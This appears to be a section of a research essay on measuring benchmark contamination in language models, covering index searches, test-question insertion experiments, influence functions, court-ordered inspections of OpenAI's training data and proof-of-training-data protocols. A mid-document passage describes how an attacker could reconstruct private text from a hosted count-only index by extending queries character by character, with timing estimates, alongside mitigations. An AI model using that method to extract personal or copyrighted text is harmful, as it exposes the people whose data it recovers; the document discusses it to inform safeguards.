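Spiesberger and colleagues found more duplicates when they checked more passages for each problem. The closest passage was a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems, but 75.9% had at least one duplicate among the closest 100. Checking more passages also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated passages, a question with no duplicates and 100 candidates has a 63% chance of at least one false match. They reduced this problem by having a stronger model recheck each match.

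The team needed two days on eight H100 processors to compute embeddings for 260 GB of text, nearly all of which came from a 1% sample of the pretraining data. At that speed, embedding the full pretraining data would take about 1,600 processor-days and cost roughly $100,000, assuming a rental price of $2.50 an hour per processor. Judging would cost extra. An academic group might not be able to afford this, but a company that trains frontier models could, and it could reuse the embeddings for every benchmark.

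### When a search supports a claim of absence

Finding a distinctive test question in an index is good evidence that it was in the indexed text. Finding nothing is harder to interpret. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) goes too far when it argues that a model "cannot have memorized" test items if its training data has no overlap with the benchmark. The study measured overlap by searching for runs of 13 words, which can miss paraphrases and translations.

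*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) defines membership in a training set in terms of n-grams, so whether a text counts as a member depends on n. If n is the length of the whole text, a copy with one changed word doesn't count. Evaluators who report that a text is absent should therefore say what they searched for, as in "no run of 13 words from this question occurs in the training text".

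Even that narrower claim requires several things to be true of the index.

The index has to cover every stage of training, including synthetic data and text licensed from publishers. The copies of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's data were in a 483-megabyte reinforcement-learning file, less than a ten-thousandth the size of the pretraining data, so an index of the pretraining text alone would have missed them. A text index also can't find the images in a benchmark such as MMMU-Pro.

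The index has to contain the text as the model received it. An index of raw web pages will include questions that the developer later filtered out, which creates false alarms. If the developer indexed the pages before having a model rewrite or translate them, the index will lack text that the evaluated model trained on.

The index also has to match the version of the model that the evaluator tests. The three models that OLMoTrace covers have slightly different post-training data, so they need separate indexes for that stage. If a developer built its model on top of another company's, the index needs to include that company's data too, because the new model may have memorized questions that appear only there.

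An outside evaluator can't confirm most of this from the search results. They can look for gaps by asking the model to write out long, unusual texts, then searching the index for them. If the model reproduces many texts that the index doesn't contain, the index may be incomplete. A single missing text would prove little. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports that models can complete some texts word for word without having trained on an exact copy. Finding all the texts wouldn't prove the index was complete either.

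### Rebuilding private text from queries

Training data can include personal information and copyrighted books, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes such material easier to find. Returning only counts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Marone and Van Durme point out that someone could extract whole documents from a hosted suffix array by repeatedly extending their queries.

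An attacker who knows how a private letter begins can recover the rest by trying each possible next character and keeping the one that gives a count above zero. With 100 possible characters and 20 milliseconds per query, each character takes at most two seconds, so a letter of 1,000 characters takes about half an hour. Infini-gram can also return the tokens that follow a given string in about 200 milliseconds, so an attacker could recover 1,000 tokens in less than four minutes.

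Marone and Van Durme's filter makes this much harder because its stored strings don't overlap. After finding one, the attacker has to guess the next 50 characters all at once. The protection is weaker for predictable text. If the attacker knows everything in a stored string except a four-digit code, there are only 10,000 possibilities to try. At the filter's error rate, about ten wrong codes would also match, leaving about 11 candidates. A developer can't limit the number of guesses once people have downloaded the filter.

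A developer that hosts the index can limit queries, but a simple cap has to be high enough for real tests. Checking a benchmark of 500 questions, each with 21 eight-word sequences, takes 10,500 queries. With the same number, an attacker could rebuild at least 105 characters of a private document, and probably about twice that.

A better safeguard is for the evaluator to submit the whole benchmark at once and receive only an overlap percentage for each question. The attack depends on using each answer to choose the next query, so a fixed list mostly prevents it, provided the evaluator can't keep submitting new lists. But the evaluator can't read the matching documents to rule out false alarms, so someone with access to the text would have to do that. OpenMined and EleutherAI have run a trial of outside access to private training data.

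## What full training data can show

An evaluator who has a model's entire training corpus can run every search in the previous section without relying on someone else's index. They can also read the page around each match, search by meaning and check the post-training data, which gives them a good estimate of *a*, the share of test questions the model was exposed to. If they know the order of the training data, they can tell whether a question appeared early or late in training. But they usually have to train more models to find out how much exposure raised the score.

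### Why exposed and unexposed questions are hard to compare

With the corpus, an evaluator can sort a benchmark into exposed and unexposed questions and compare the model's accuracy on each. As noted earlier, this gives the wrong inflation if one group is easier than the other. The true figure depends on cₑ, the accuracy the model would have had on the *exposed* questions without exposure:

a(s − cₑ)

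In the earlier example, the model got 95 of 100 exposed questions right and 280 of 400 unexposed ones. Those results fit all of these cases:

| The exposed questions are | Right without exposure | True inflation | Estimate from the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier than the others | 85 of 100 | 2 points | 5 points |
| Equally hard | 70 of 100 | 5 points | 5 points |
| Harder | 45 of 100 | 10 points | 5 points |

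Even a perfect search of the corpus can't show which row is correct, because it reveals only which questions are exposed.

Exposed questions are rarely a random sample of a benchmark. Older questions have had more time to spread online and are often easier. People may also explain a popular question on many pages that never quote it, and a model could learn the method from those pages. Both raise cₑ, but people also repost notoriously hard problems, which lowers it. Dieuwke Hupkes of Meta warns in a keynote abstract in CONDA's *The First Data Contamination Workshop* (2024) that contamination and its impact are "far from trivial to assess" even with access to the training corpus.

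Developers still rely on this comparison. *HRM-Text* (2026), which describes small language models, sorts test questions by the share of their tokens that match the training data. The 1B model scored 81.1 on the 5,904 questions from the reading test DROP that counted as clean. The developers conclude that exposure probably didn't drive their results. The clean score is good evidence that the model can do the task, but it doesn't show how the model would have done on the other questions without exposure.

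Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured how badly such comparisons can go wrong. They used two models with 8 billion parameters that had trained on the same text, except that one had also seen copies of test questions. The other model's score showed what the true result should be. They assembled many versions of a 500-question MMLU test in which 30% of the questions were exposed, and tried several corrections. These are the typical errors, in percentage points, when the model had seen 64 or 256 copies of each exposed question:

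| Correction | Exposed at random | Only easy questions exposed | Only hard questions exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Give less weight to questions that look exposed | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Replace their results with a prediction | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

When only easy questions were exposed, the uncorrected score was almost right, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. Removing them made the estimate worse, because the remaining questions were harder on average than the full test. When only hard questions were exposed, removing them left a test that was too easy.

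The team used token probabilities to judge which questions the model had likely seen in training. An evaluator with the training corpus could search it for the questions instead and avoid some of the error in that judgment, but the questions left after removing the exposed ones would still be unrepresentative.

The last correction estimates cₑ by using another language model to judge how hard each question is. In the example above, if the other model's results suggest that the tested model would have answered 45 of the 100 exposed questions correctly had it not seen them, the corrected score is (280 + 45) / 500, or 65%. This was the best of the three methods when exposure was random, but it was off by 15 points when only hard questions were exposed. Like ConStat's reference models, the other model may have seen the test.

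### Planting test questions in the training data

If a researcher chooses at random which questions go into the training data, the exposed and unexposed questions are equally hard on average, so a large difference in accuracy must come from exposure.

Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch this way, using questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They gave each model about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, an amount often called "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model that popularized it. The gains are in percentage points:

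| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy on unseen questions | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 12 copies | Gain from 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

With 144 copies, every model got about 96% right, so the weaker models gained more simply because they had started lower.

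Most recent models train on far more text per parameter, which makes exposure to test questions matter less. When the team trained the smallest model on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times that amount, 12 copies had no detectable effect. But larger models memorize more from the same text. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies raised the smallest model's accuracy by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. A frontier model is both larger and trained on more text, which have opposite effects on inflation, so its inflation can't be estimated from this table.

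Random assignment works only if exposure to one question doesn't help with another, and benchmarks contain many near-duplicates. In PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, two questions ask how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". If a researcher planted one and held back the other, the model might get both right, and the comparison would understate the effect of exposure. Bordt and colleagues removed 7,386 of PIQA's 16,113 questions for this reason. They also compared a heavily exposed model with a clean one on 10,000 questions that neither had seen, and the two scored 42.2% and 41.9%.

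In their MATH experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues had models with 34 million to 344 million parameters write out solutions. Adding ten or fewer copies of the test to the training data barely changed the scores, which jumped at around 100 copies. One hundred copies is a very large amount, about 140 million tokens, equal to 2% of the text the largest model trained on and 20% of the text the smallest trained on.

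Part of the reason may be that a written solution has many tokens, and the model can get any of them wrong. If it has a 99% chance of producing each memorized token correctly, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. The team also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Consistent with this explanation, the largest model's accuracy with 316 copies then fell by about 45% on short solutions and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

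Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that high sampling temperatures could expose memorization, but the models they tested had no real mathematical ability. A capable model may also make more mistakes at a high temperature, so a drop in its score would be harder to interpret.

A single copy of the test in the training data made the correct solutions more probable than the team estimates an unexposed model could make them with any amount of computing power. The estimate extrapolates from very small models, so I wouldn't put much weight on "any amount". But exposure clearly changed the probabilities long before it produced correct answers, so a check based on token probabilities can find exposure that hasn't inflated the score.

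### The Hubble models

The two models in the MMLU simulation come from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), the largest public experiment of this kind. The team trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Both models in each pair were trained on the same web text, but one model's data also included planted passages, including test questions with their answers. The team randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The planted text made up 0.016% of the 500-billion-token corpus.

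Zhang and Stadie used the published scores to calculate how much the 8-billion-parameter model gained after training on 500 billion tokens. Averaged over MMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the gains on exposed questions were:

| Copies of each question | Gain in accuracy | Inflation if a fifth of the benchmark is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 4 | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
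| 16 | 20.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 64 | 38.0 points | 7.6 points |
| 256 | 40.3 points | 8.1 points |

The last column multiplies each gain by 0.2, as in the formula. These models are much larger than those in the other experiments but still small by current standards.

Even a clean twin isn't a perfect reference. On questions that neither model had seen, the exposed model scored 2.2 points lower than its twin, and Zhang and Stadie subtracted this difference from their results. The subtraction is right if the difference was due to chance, but it hides a real effect if the planted questions made the model worse at other questions. Training several pairs would help to settle this. In a much smaller experiment, Shihab and colleagues used five exposed runs and five matching clean ones. They found that paraphrases left a weaker trace than exact copies but a stronger one than copies with the words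 shuffled.

Researchers can also use the Hubble models to check tests meant for closed models, because the corpus is public and the team chose how many copies of each question to include. Wei, Li and colleagues tried Min-K%++ on the MMLU questions. Its AUC was 56% for questions with one copy, 79% for those with 16, and 100% for those with 64 or more. The method is nearly useless for single copies, which hardly raise scores, but it is also far from reliable at 16 copies, which raised scores by about 20 points on average.

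Wei, Li and colleagues propose that developers also plant some test questions in their own models' training data at known, random rates, so that evaluators can measure how strongly exposure affects each model. In their simulations, ten planted examples were enough to calibrate a test of whether a question had been memorized. Planted Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as planted test questions and reduced the typical error on MMLU from 13.1 points to 5.5 when exposure was heavy and random.

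This would give an outsider some of the benefits of an insertion experiment without a second training run. However, the developer has to agree before training starts. A correction calibrated on exact copies also may not work for paraphrases, which the simulations didn't include.

### What the order of the data adds

Whether a model memorizes a question can depend on when the question appears in training, as well as how often. The Hubble team trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the passages only during certain parts of training. A model that saw all the copies in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training. One that saw them all in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw the same copies spread throughout.

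Bordt and colleagues got a slightly different result. As in the other study, their models remembered questions from early in training worst, but they remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training. The two studies used different models and amounts of text, so it's hard to say which result would hold for a frontier model.

Repeated passes over the same data may also have less effect than copies within one pass. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) tested models that predict sequences of numbers. In one of them, eight copies of a test series within the first pass left a detectable trace, while one copy seen in each of ten passes did not. The paper presents this result as only suggestive, because the two conditions differed in other ways. Evaluators still have reason to record when each copy appeared, as well as the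 total number of copies.

With the order and the training settings, an evaluator can estimate roughly how much a model has forgotten. Many developers use weight decay, which slightly shrinks all of a model's parameters at every step. If the learning rate is γ and the weight decay is λ, each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − γλ, so after t steps the share of an earlier update that remains is about

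e^(−γλt)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. In practice the learning rate changes during training, so the evaluator has to multiply together the decay factors from all the steps.

Bordt and colleagues found that their small models forgot test questions faster than this calculation predicts. Applying it to larger models, they estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. Nobody has checked this by retraining Llama, and early text can affect what a model learns later even after the original update has faded. The calculation is most useful for deciding which exposures to worry about, since test questions in the last tenth of training deserve much more attention than those in the first.

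### Effects on questions the model has not seen

After the Hubble models were trained on some test questions, their accuracy on unseen questions stayed about the same on most benchmarks but fell on WinoGrande. The team had planted only one sentence from each WinoGrande pair in the training data. The exposed models did worse on the partners of planted sentences than on completely new sentences, presumably because they repeated the memorized answer.

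A comparison with those partners would therefore overstate the effect of exposure. Training Olmo 3 on half the MuSR questions had the opposite result, raising scores on the other half almost as much. Olmo 3 was trained on its questions after it was already a capable model, whereas the Hubble models were trained on theirs among billions of ordinary web pages. That difference could explain the results, though the benchmarks differ too.

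Training on planted outcomes can also shift a model's forecasts for unrelated events. To test their methods for forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie trained one copy of a Qwen model on articles that revealed the outcomes of certain events and another on the same articles with the outcomes removed. Because 83% of the planted events had not happened, the first model learned to give lower probabilities in general. For events it had read nothing about, its average probability was 9.7 percentage points lower than the second model's. This made its later forecasts worse, which partly explains why the drop at the cutoff was about twice the true effect of the planted outcomes.

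The Hubble team also trained models on paraphrases of MMLU questions, and they did no better than chance on the original wording. This seems to conflict with the large gains Yang and colleagues got from reworded questions, but the Hubble models may have been too weak to recognize a reworded question. They had trained on only 100 billion tokens, and at that stage even the clean 8-billion-parameter model scored just 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The result is therefore weak evidence about stronger models.

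### Counterfactual memorization

Insertion experiments measure the average effect of exposure on a group of questions. An evaluator might also want to know whether a model solved one particular problem because it had seen it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) give a definition in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For a text x, it is

mem(x) = average performance of models trained with x − average performance of models trained without x

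Suppose a researcher trains 20 models on data that includes a question and 20 on the same data without it. If 18 of the first group and 12 of the second answer it correctly, the question's score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. For "What is 2 + 2?", all 40 models would answer correctly, so the score would be zero even though they could all recite the answer. The score therefore distinguishes between what a model learned from a particular text and what it would have known anyway.

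The average of this score over all exposed questions is s − cₑ. Multiplying that average by *a* gives the inflation if exposure to one question doesn't affect the others.

Measuring the score one question at a time, by removing each question from the training data and retraining the model, would take an enormous amount of computation. Training one 8-billion-parameter Hubble model on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 hours of processor time on A100 chips. Doing this for 500 questions would take 500 such runs, or 3.8 million hours, and a single run per question would be too noisy to trust. If a frontier model needs 100,000 times as much computation, one extra run would take the equivalent of 762 million hours.

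It is much cheaper to measure many questions at once. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the same collection of texts, so that every text was in some models' training data and not in others'. Random halves would work in the same way, and the precision depends on how many models the researcher trains. For a question that models get right about half the time:

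| Models trained | Standard error for one question | Standard error for the average of 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 1 point |
| 400 | 5 points | 0.2 points |

The last column assumes that chance errors on different questions are independent. Twenty runs would then be enough to measure average inflation quite well, but not to identify which questions the model had memorized. Developers normally train a frontier model only once, so even 20 runs are not feasible.

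Like the comparison between the two halves of MuSR, this design misses any improvement that carries over to unseen questions. Measuring the total effect requires a twin model trained on completely clean data.

"Without x" also has to mean without any version of x. In the Hubble results, increasing the number of copies from 64 to 256 added only 2.3 points, or about 0.012 points per additional copy. A researcher who removed one copy out of 256 would therefore find almost no effect, and multiplying that effect by 256 would give about 3 points instead of the actual 40. Paraphrases that a string search misses could hide memorization in the same way.

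Some versions of this experiment need less computing power. An evaluator could run it on smaller models, but these memorize less from the same text. They could also start from a copy of the model saved partway through training and repeat only the rest, as Bordt and colleagues did with OLMo-7B, using four H100 processors for six weeks. If the test questions were only in the post-training data, the evaluator could repeat just post-training without them. That would be the most practical experiment for a case like Olmo 3's copies of ZebraLogic, if the developer supplied the saved model and its training code.

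### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document without training a new model. As a simple example, suppose 100 numbers have an average of 50, and one of them is 150. To estimate how much the average would fall without that number, we can divide its distance from the average by 100. This gives 1, and the exact answer is 1.01. The estimate is close because one number has only a small effect on the total.

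For a language model, the estimate for a training document d and an answer q is

influence(d, q) = −∇log p(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here ∇log p(q) describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the probability of the answer, and ∇L(d) describes how they would affect the model's error on the document. H describes how the total training error curves around the current parameters, which determines how far the model would shift if the document were given slightly more weight in training. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

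In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million documents from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. The mathematics questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation.

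The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematics questions, they rarely contained the answer with the smaller model and never did with the larger. The most influential documents for mathematics tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code. The same documents also tended to influence the models' answers to many questions of the same type, whereas the answer to each factual question depended on a mostly different set.

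This is some of the best evidence that models can solve problems by applying a learned method instead of recalling an answer. The evidence comes from simple problems that the researchers wrote themselves, so it doesn't show how the same models answered questions from a public benchmark with hundreds of copies online.

The sample was also a small part of the pretraining data, so documents with the exact answers may have been outside it. This is more likely for an arithmetic problem with arbitrary numbers than for a well-known fact that appears on thousands of pages.

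The method is approximate. H is far too large to calculate for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers use a simpler version that treats layers as independent. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that a document's effect grows in proportion to its weight, neither of which is quite true of language models. The second assumption is especially doubtful when the training data contains many copies of a test, because removing one copy does nothing but removing all of them changes the answer.

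Bordt and colleagues retrained their models partly to avoid such errors. For an evaluator with access to a frontier model's data, influence functions are probably more useful for finding suspicious documents than for calculating score inflation. A document that ranks near the top and contains a paraphrase of the test question is worth reading, even if its influence score is only roughly right.

### Training on the type of task

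A developer may train a model on thousands of problems that resemble a benchmark without including any of its questions. An evaluator with the full corpus could see this, but people disagree about what to call it.

One view is that practising on other problems is ordinary learning, not contamination, because it doesn't expose the model to the test. People who want to get better at algebra practise algebra, and GSM8K comes with a separate set of training questions for this purpose. Wei, Li and colleagues implicitly take this view by treating improvement on unseen questions as generalization that needs no correction. Some evidence suggests that practice teaches more than the test format. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models on MATH's training problems, correct solutions to new versions of the test problems became more probable in 14 of 17 conditions.

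The opposing view is that a benchmark is meant to measure a broader skill, and practice can raise the score without improving that skill. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization and give Olmo 3's improvement on MuSR as their example. If one developer has practised for a test and another hasn't, the first developer's model also looks generally better when it may only be better prepared.

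In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) accept that training models on practice material for a test is legitimate, but argue that it spoils comparisons between them. They found that newer models beat older ones on MMLU and GSM8K even with the same amount of pretraining compute. That advantage largely disappeared after they trained all the models on the same practice material, so much of the apparent progress had come from better preparation for these tests.

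Which view is right depends on what the score is used to conclude. It doesn't matter that a model learned from similar problems if a school just wants it to solve grade-school word problems, but it matters a great deal if a government uses the same score to judge how well the model reasons in general. I think it is clearer to use "contamination" only for exposure to the test itself and to report practice on similar problems separately, because the remedies differ. Removing the exposed questions doesn't address practice, but testing the same skill with a different benchmark can show how far the practice carries over.

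Evaluators can also give every model the same practice before comparing them, but this requires permission to train the models and can interfere with memorized answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, training on MATH's practice problems made the correct test solutions more probable for models previously trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but less probable for models trained on more than ten, apparently because those models forgot some of what they had memorized. An evaluator who saw only this drop might think the practice had made the model worse at mathematics.

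## How outsiders have examined private training data

Outsiders have rarely searched a developer's private training data. In the best-documented cases, they were looking for biological agents and copyrighted works, but the restrictions they faced would also affect an evaluator looking for test questions.

### A remote search at EleutherAI

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying private data, worked with the research group EleutherAI to search a training set that the evaluator could not read. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how it worked:

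1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but none of its private content.
2. They wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the code, then ran it on the real data.
4. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary, without the matching documents.

The real data consisted of over 200,000 documents from two existing collections and a private set supplied by the UK's AI Safety Institute. The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless biological agents, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The program scored documents by how often they used a term, with more weight for terms that were rare in the collection. OpenMined knew which documents were relevant, so it could measure precision (the share of returned documents that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the search returned):

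| Search term | Share of documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

OpenMined only wanted to know whether the agents appeared in the data, and these results are good enough for that. An evaluator measuring how much of a benchmark is in the data would need a more accurate search. The "RSV" search returned more than five documents for every relevant one in the data (0.60 / 0.11), so counting its results would greatly overstate the amount of relevant text.

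A search for test questions could be more precise, because the evaluator knows the exact wording. OpenMined's software is more flexible than an index that only counts strings. It accepts any Python program, so an evaluator could use string matching, semantic search or both. But the evaluator in this trial had no access to the model, so even a perfect search would have shown only which questions were in the data.

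The code review is a problem for held-out tests because the host would see any questions in the program. For exact matching, the evaluator could replace each run of eight words with a hash, a short code that is calculated from the text and hard to reverse. The host would hash its own text the same way and compare the codes, so it would mostly learn about phrases it already had. This doesn't work for paraphrases, because changing one word changes the hash completely.

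The evaluator also could not tune the search by reading the documents it had missed. OpenMined concluded that evaluators should measure how well a search works before they send it. To test a search for benchmark questions, they could plant exact copies, paraphrases and translations of some of the questions in a public collection and count how many the search finds.

The trial shows that remote searches are feasible. However, EleutherAI had less to lose than a company with secret data, and 200,000 documents is tiny by current standards. The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the program on the promised data. OpenMined lists proof that the promised data was used as future work.

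### Inspecting OpenAI's data in copyright cases

Copyright lawsuits have given outsiders access to much larger collections. Authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates reached an agreement with OpenAI that let their representatives inspect its training data. According to Futurism, this was the first time OpenAI had shown the data to an outside party.

The inspection was to take place at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. Visitors had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and could not bring phones, cameras or computers. They could make notes and take them away under supervision, but not copy any training data, according to a press report quoted in the forum thread *Open AI to show its work*.

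An evaluator wouldn't need to copy the data, since a list of matching questions would be enough to calculate the overlap. A lack of computing power would be a bigger obstacle, especially for semantic search.

The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in December 2023, had a similar arrangement. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it did not "currently have tools to search" its training datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco with laptops for searching the data, and the court ordered the parties to set one up.

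News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes the Times, report in a July court filing that the searches were disrupted nearly a dozen times in the first week. They also say that OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had supplied in advance and shut down searches that were still running.

OpenAI had provided the publishers' teams with two virtual machines for searching its training data. Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly deleted evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024) reported that on November 14, 2024, after the teams had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers mistakenly erased the search data on one machine. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders, so the publishers could no longer use the files to trace where their articles appeared in the training data.

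OpenAI disputes this account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. OpenAI says that the Times had requested a change to the machine's setup, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times should not have been using for storage. It also says that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to repeat its searches. On either account, the publishers lost work because their only copy was on a machine that OpenAI controlled. An evaluator could reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the search code elsewhere and arranging regular backups of the results.

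The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. They now allege that OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data for their articles, as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe. Their evidence includes testimony from an OpenAI representative in April 2026, but much of it is redacted in the public version of the filing. They want the court to penalize OpenAI, partly for misrepresenting what it could search.

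OpenAI told the publishers in early 2025 that the Giraffe tool they had identified didn't do what they were asking for. In August 2026, it accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). No ruling on the publishers' request for penalties had surfaced by early December.

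OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for benchmark questions before it released the model in March 2023, which suggests that a developer can search for test questions without building much new software. The search doesn't show whether OpenAI had an efficient way to look for millions of articles, because a slow scan is enough to check a few benchmarks.

Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (February 2025) reported a different arrangement, in which a court ordered another AI developer to produce its training dataset under a security protocol that the parties had to file confidentially.

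An inspection covers only data that still exists. In the authors' case, OpenAI had deleted a set of pirated books that the authors say it used to train ChatGPT. In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to share its in-house lawyers' messages about deleted training datasets, as Law360 reported. OpenAI asked a more senior judge to overturn the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). If a developer deletes data after training, an evaluator who searches the rest could wrongly conclude that the training data never included a test.

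### Proving use is different from measuring an effect

In the news case, the publishers now emphasize the 10.8 million articles they say OpenAI took, while OpenAI emphasizes the 24 word-for-word reproductions it counts in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

The publishers' figure and OpenAI's can both be right, because the first is evidence of presence in the training data and the second is evidence of recall, and a model can train on an article without ever reproducing it. OpenAI's figure is also weak evidence of how much the model could reproduce, since most users never ask for an old news article, whereas a recall probe asks for specific text. OpenAI also introduced a filter to block such reproductions. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million conversations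 from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Neither number would help an evaluator estimate score inflation, which requires estimating what the model would have scored without exposure. The court has to decide whether OpenAI's use of the articles was legal. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), that depends partly on whether the training transformed the articles and whether ChatGPT's answers compete with them.

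Publishers and evaluators should therefore search for different things. A publisher trying to prove use needs to find only one copy of its article in the training data. One copy of a test question may hardly matter to an evaluator, since a single copy raised accuracy by only about 1 point in the Hubble models. But an evaluator also needs to find pages that pose the same problem in new words, because they could teach the model to solve the test question. Such pages may be of no interest to a copyright holder, since copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself.

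The evaluator also needs to know how the model did on each question, and they can't find that out in a room that has the training text but no model.

### A protocol for checking the training data

Under both arrangements, an inspector can search all the data on a machine and still not know whether the developer trained the model on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check, called proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier a "training transcript" that contains the data, the training code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training.

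The process begins before training. The developer hashes each document, joins the hashes together, adds a random number and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, r is the random number, and ∘ means joining end to end. The result, s, is the seed that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing even one character in a document gives a completely different seed and therefore a different order. This makes it very hard to train on one dataset and later invent another that would have produced the same checkpoints.

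After training, the verifier does the following:

1. Check that the last checkpoint is the model under examination.
2. Recalculate the seed from the data and check that it gives the reported starting weights and order.
3. Take a sample of the documents from each segment of training (the part between two checkpoints) and test whether the model fits them unusually well at the end of that segment.
4. Look for segments where the weights changed by an unusual amount, or where the model's error on held-out text jumped.
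5. Retrain the suspicious segments, plus some random ones, from the checkpoint before each. The result should be close to the next reported checkpoint, though not identical, because computer hardware introduces small differences.

Step 3 works because models temporarily memorize what they have just read. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = average error on held-out text − error on d

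Suppose the average error on held-out text stays at 3.0 throughout a segment. If the error on one of the segment's documents falls from 2.9 to 2.7, M rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Documents from other parts of training should show no such rise on average. If many of the segment's documents also show no such rise, the developer may have left them out of training or invented the checkpoint.

### What the protocol costs and misses

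Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. For each segment, the verifier calculates the model's error on four samples, each equal to 1% of the segment's data. Calculating the error takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 0.01 × ⅓, or 1.3%.

That excludes retraining, which can take much more compute. In the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, and saved a checkpoint after each of 18 segments. Retraining two segments would take another 11% of the compute used in the original run. With more frequent checkpoints, each segment would take less compute to retrain, but the developer would have to store more copies of the model.

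The protocol's main weakness for detecting benchmark contamination is that it can miss small additions to the data. Choi and colleagues simulated a developer who secretly added GitHub text equal to 5% of one segment. The sampling test in step 3 didn't detect the addition, because the verifier couldn't test for text it didn't have. The weights did change by a suspicious amount, and retraining the segment confirmed the problem. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol would miss a modest amount of text added to only a few segments.

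A benchmark is much smaller than the additions they tested. Each segment in their experiment had about 490 million tokens, so a 5% addition is nearly 25 million, whereas a 500-question benchmark might have only 27,000. Adding 144 copies of the benchmark would enlarge one segment by only 0.8%, yet that many copies raised accuracy by more than 40 points in Bordt and colleagues' models. If the addition left no visible sign, a verifier who retrained two of the 18 segments at random would have only an 11% chance of including the altered one, and even then the difference might be too small to notice.

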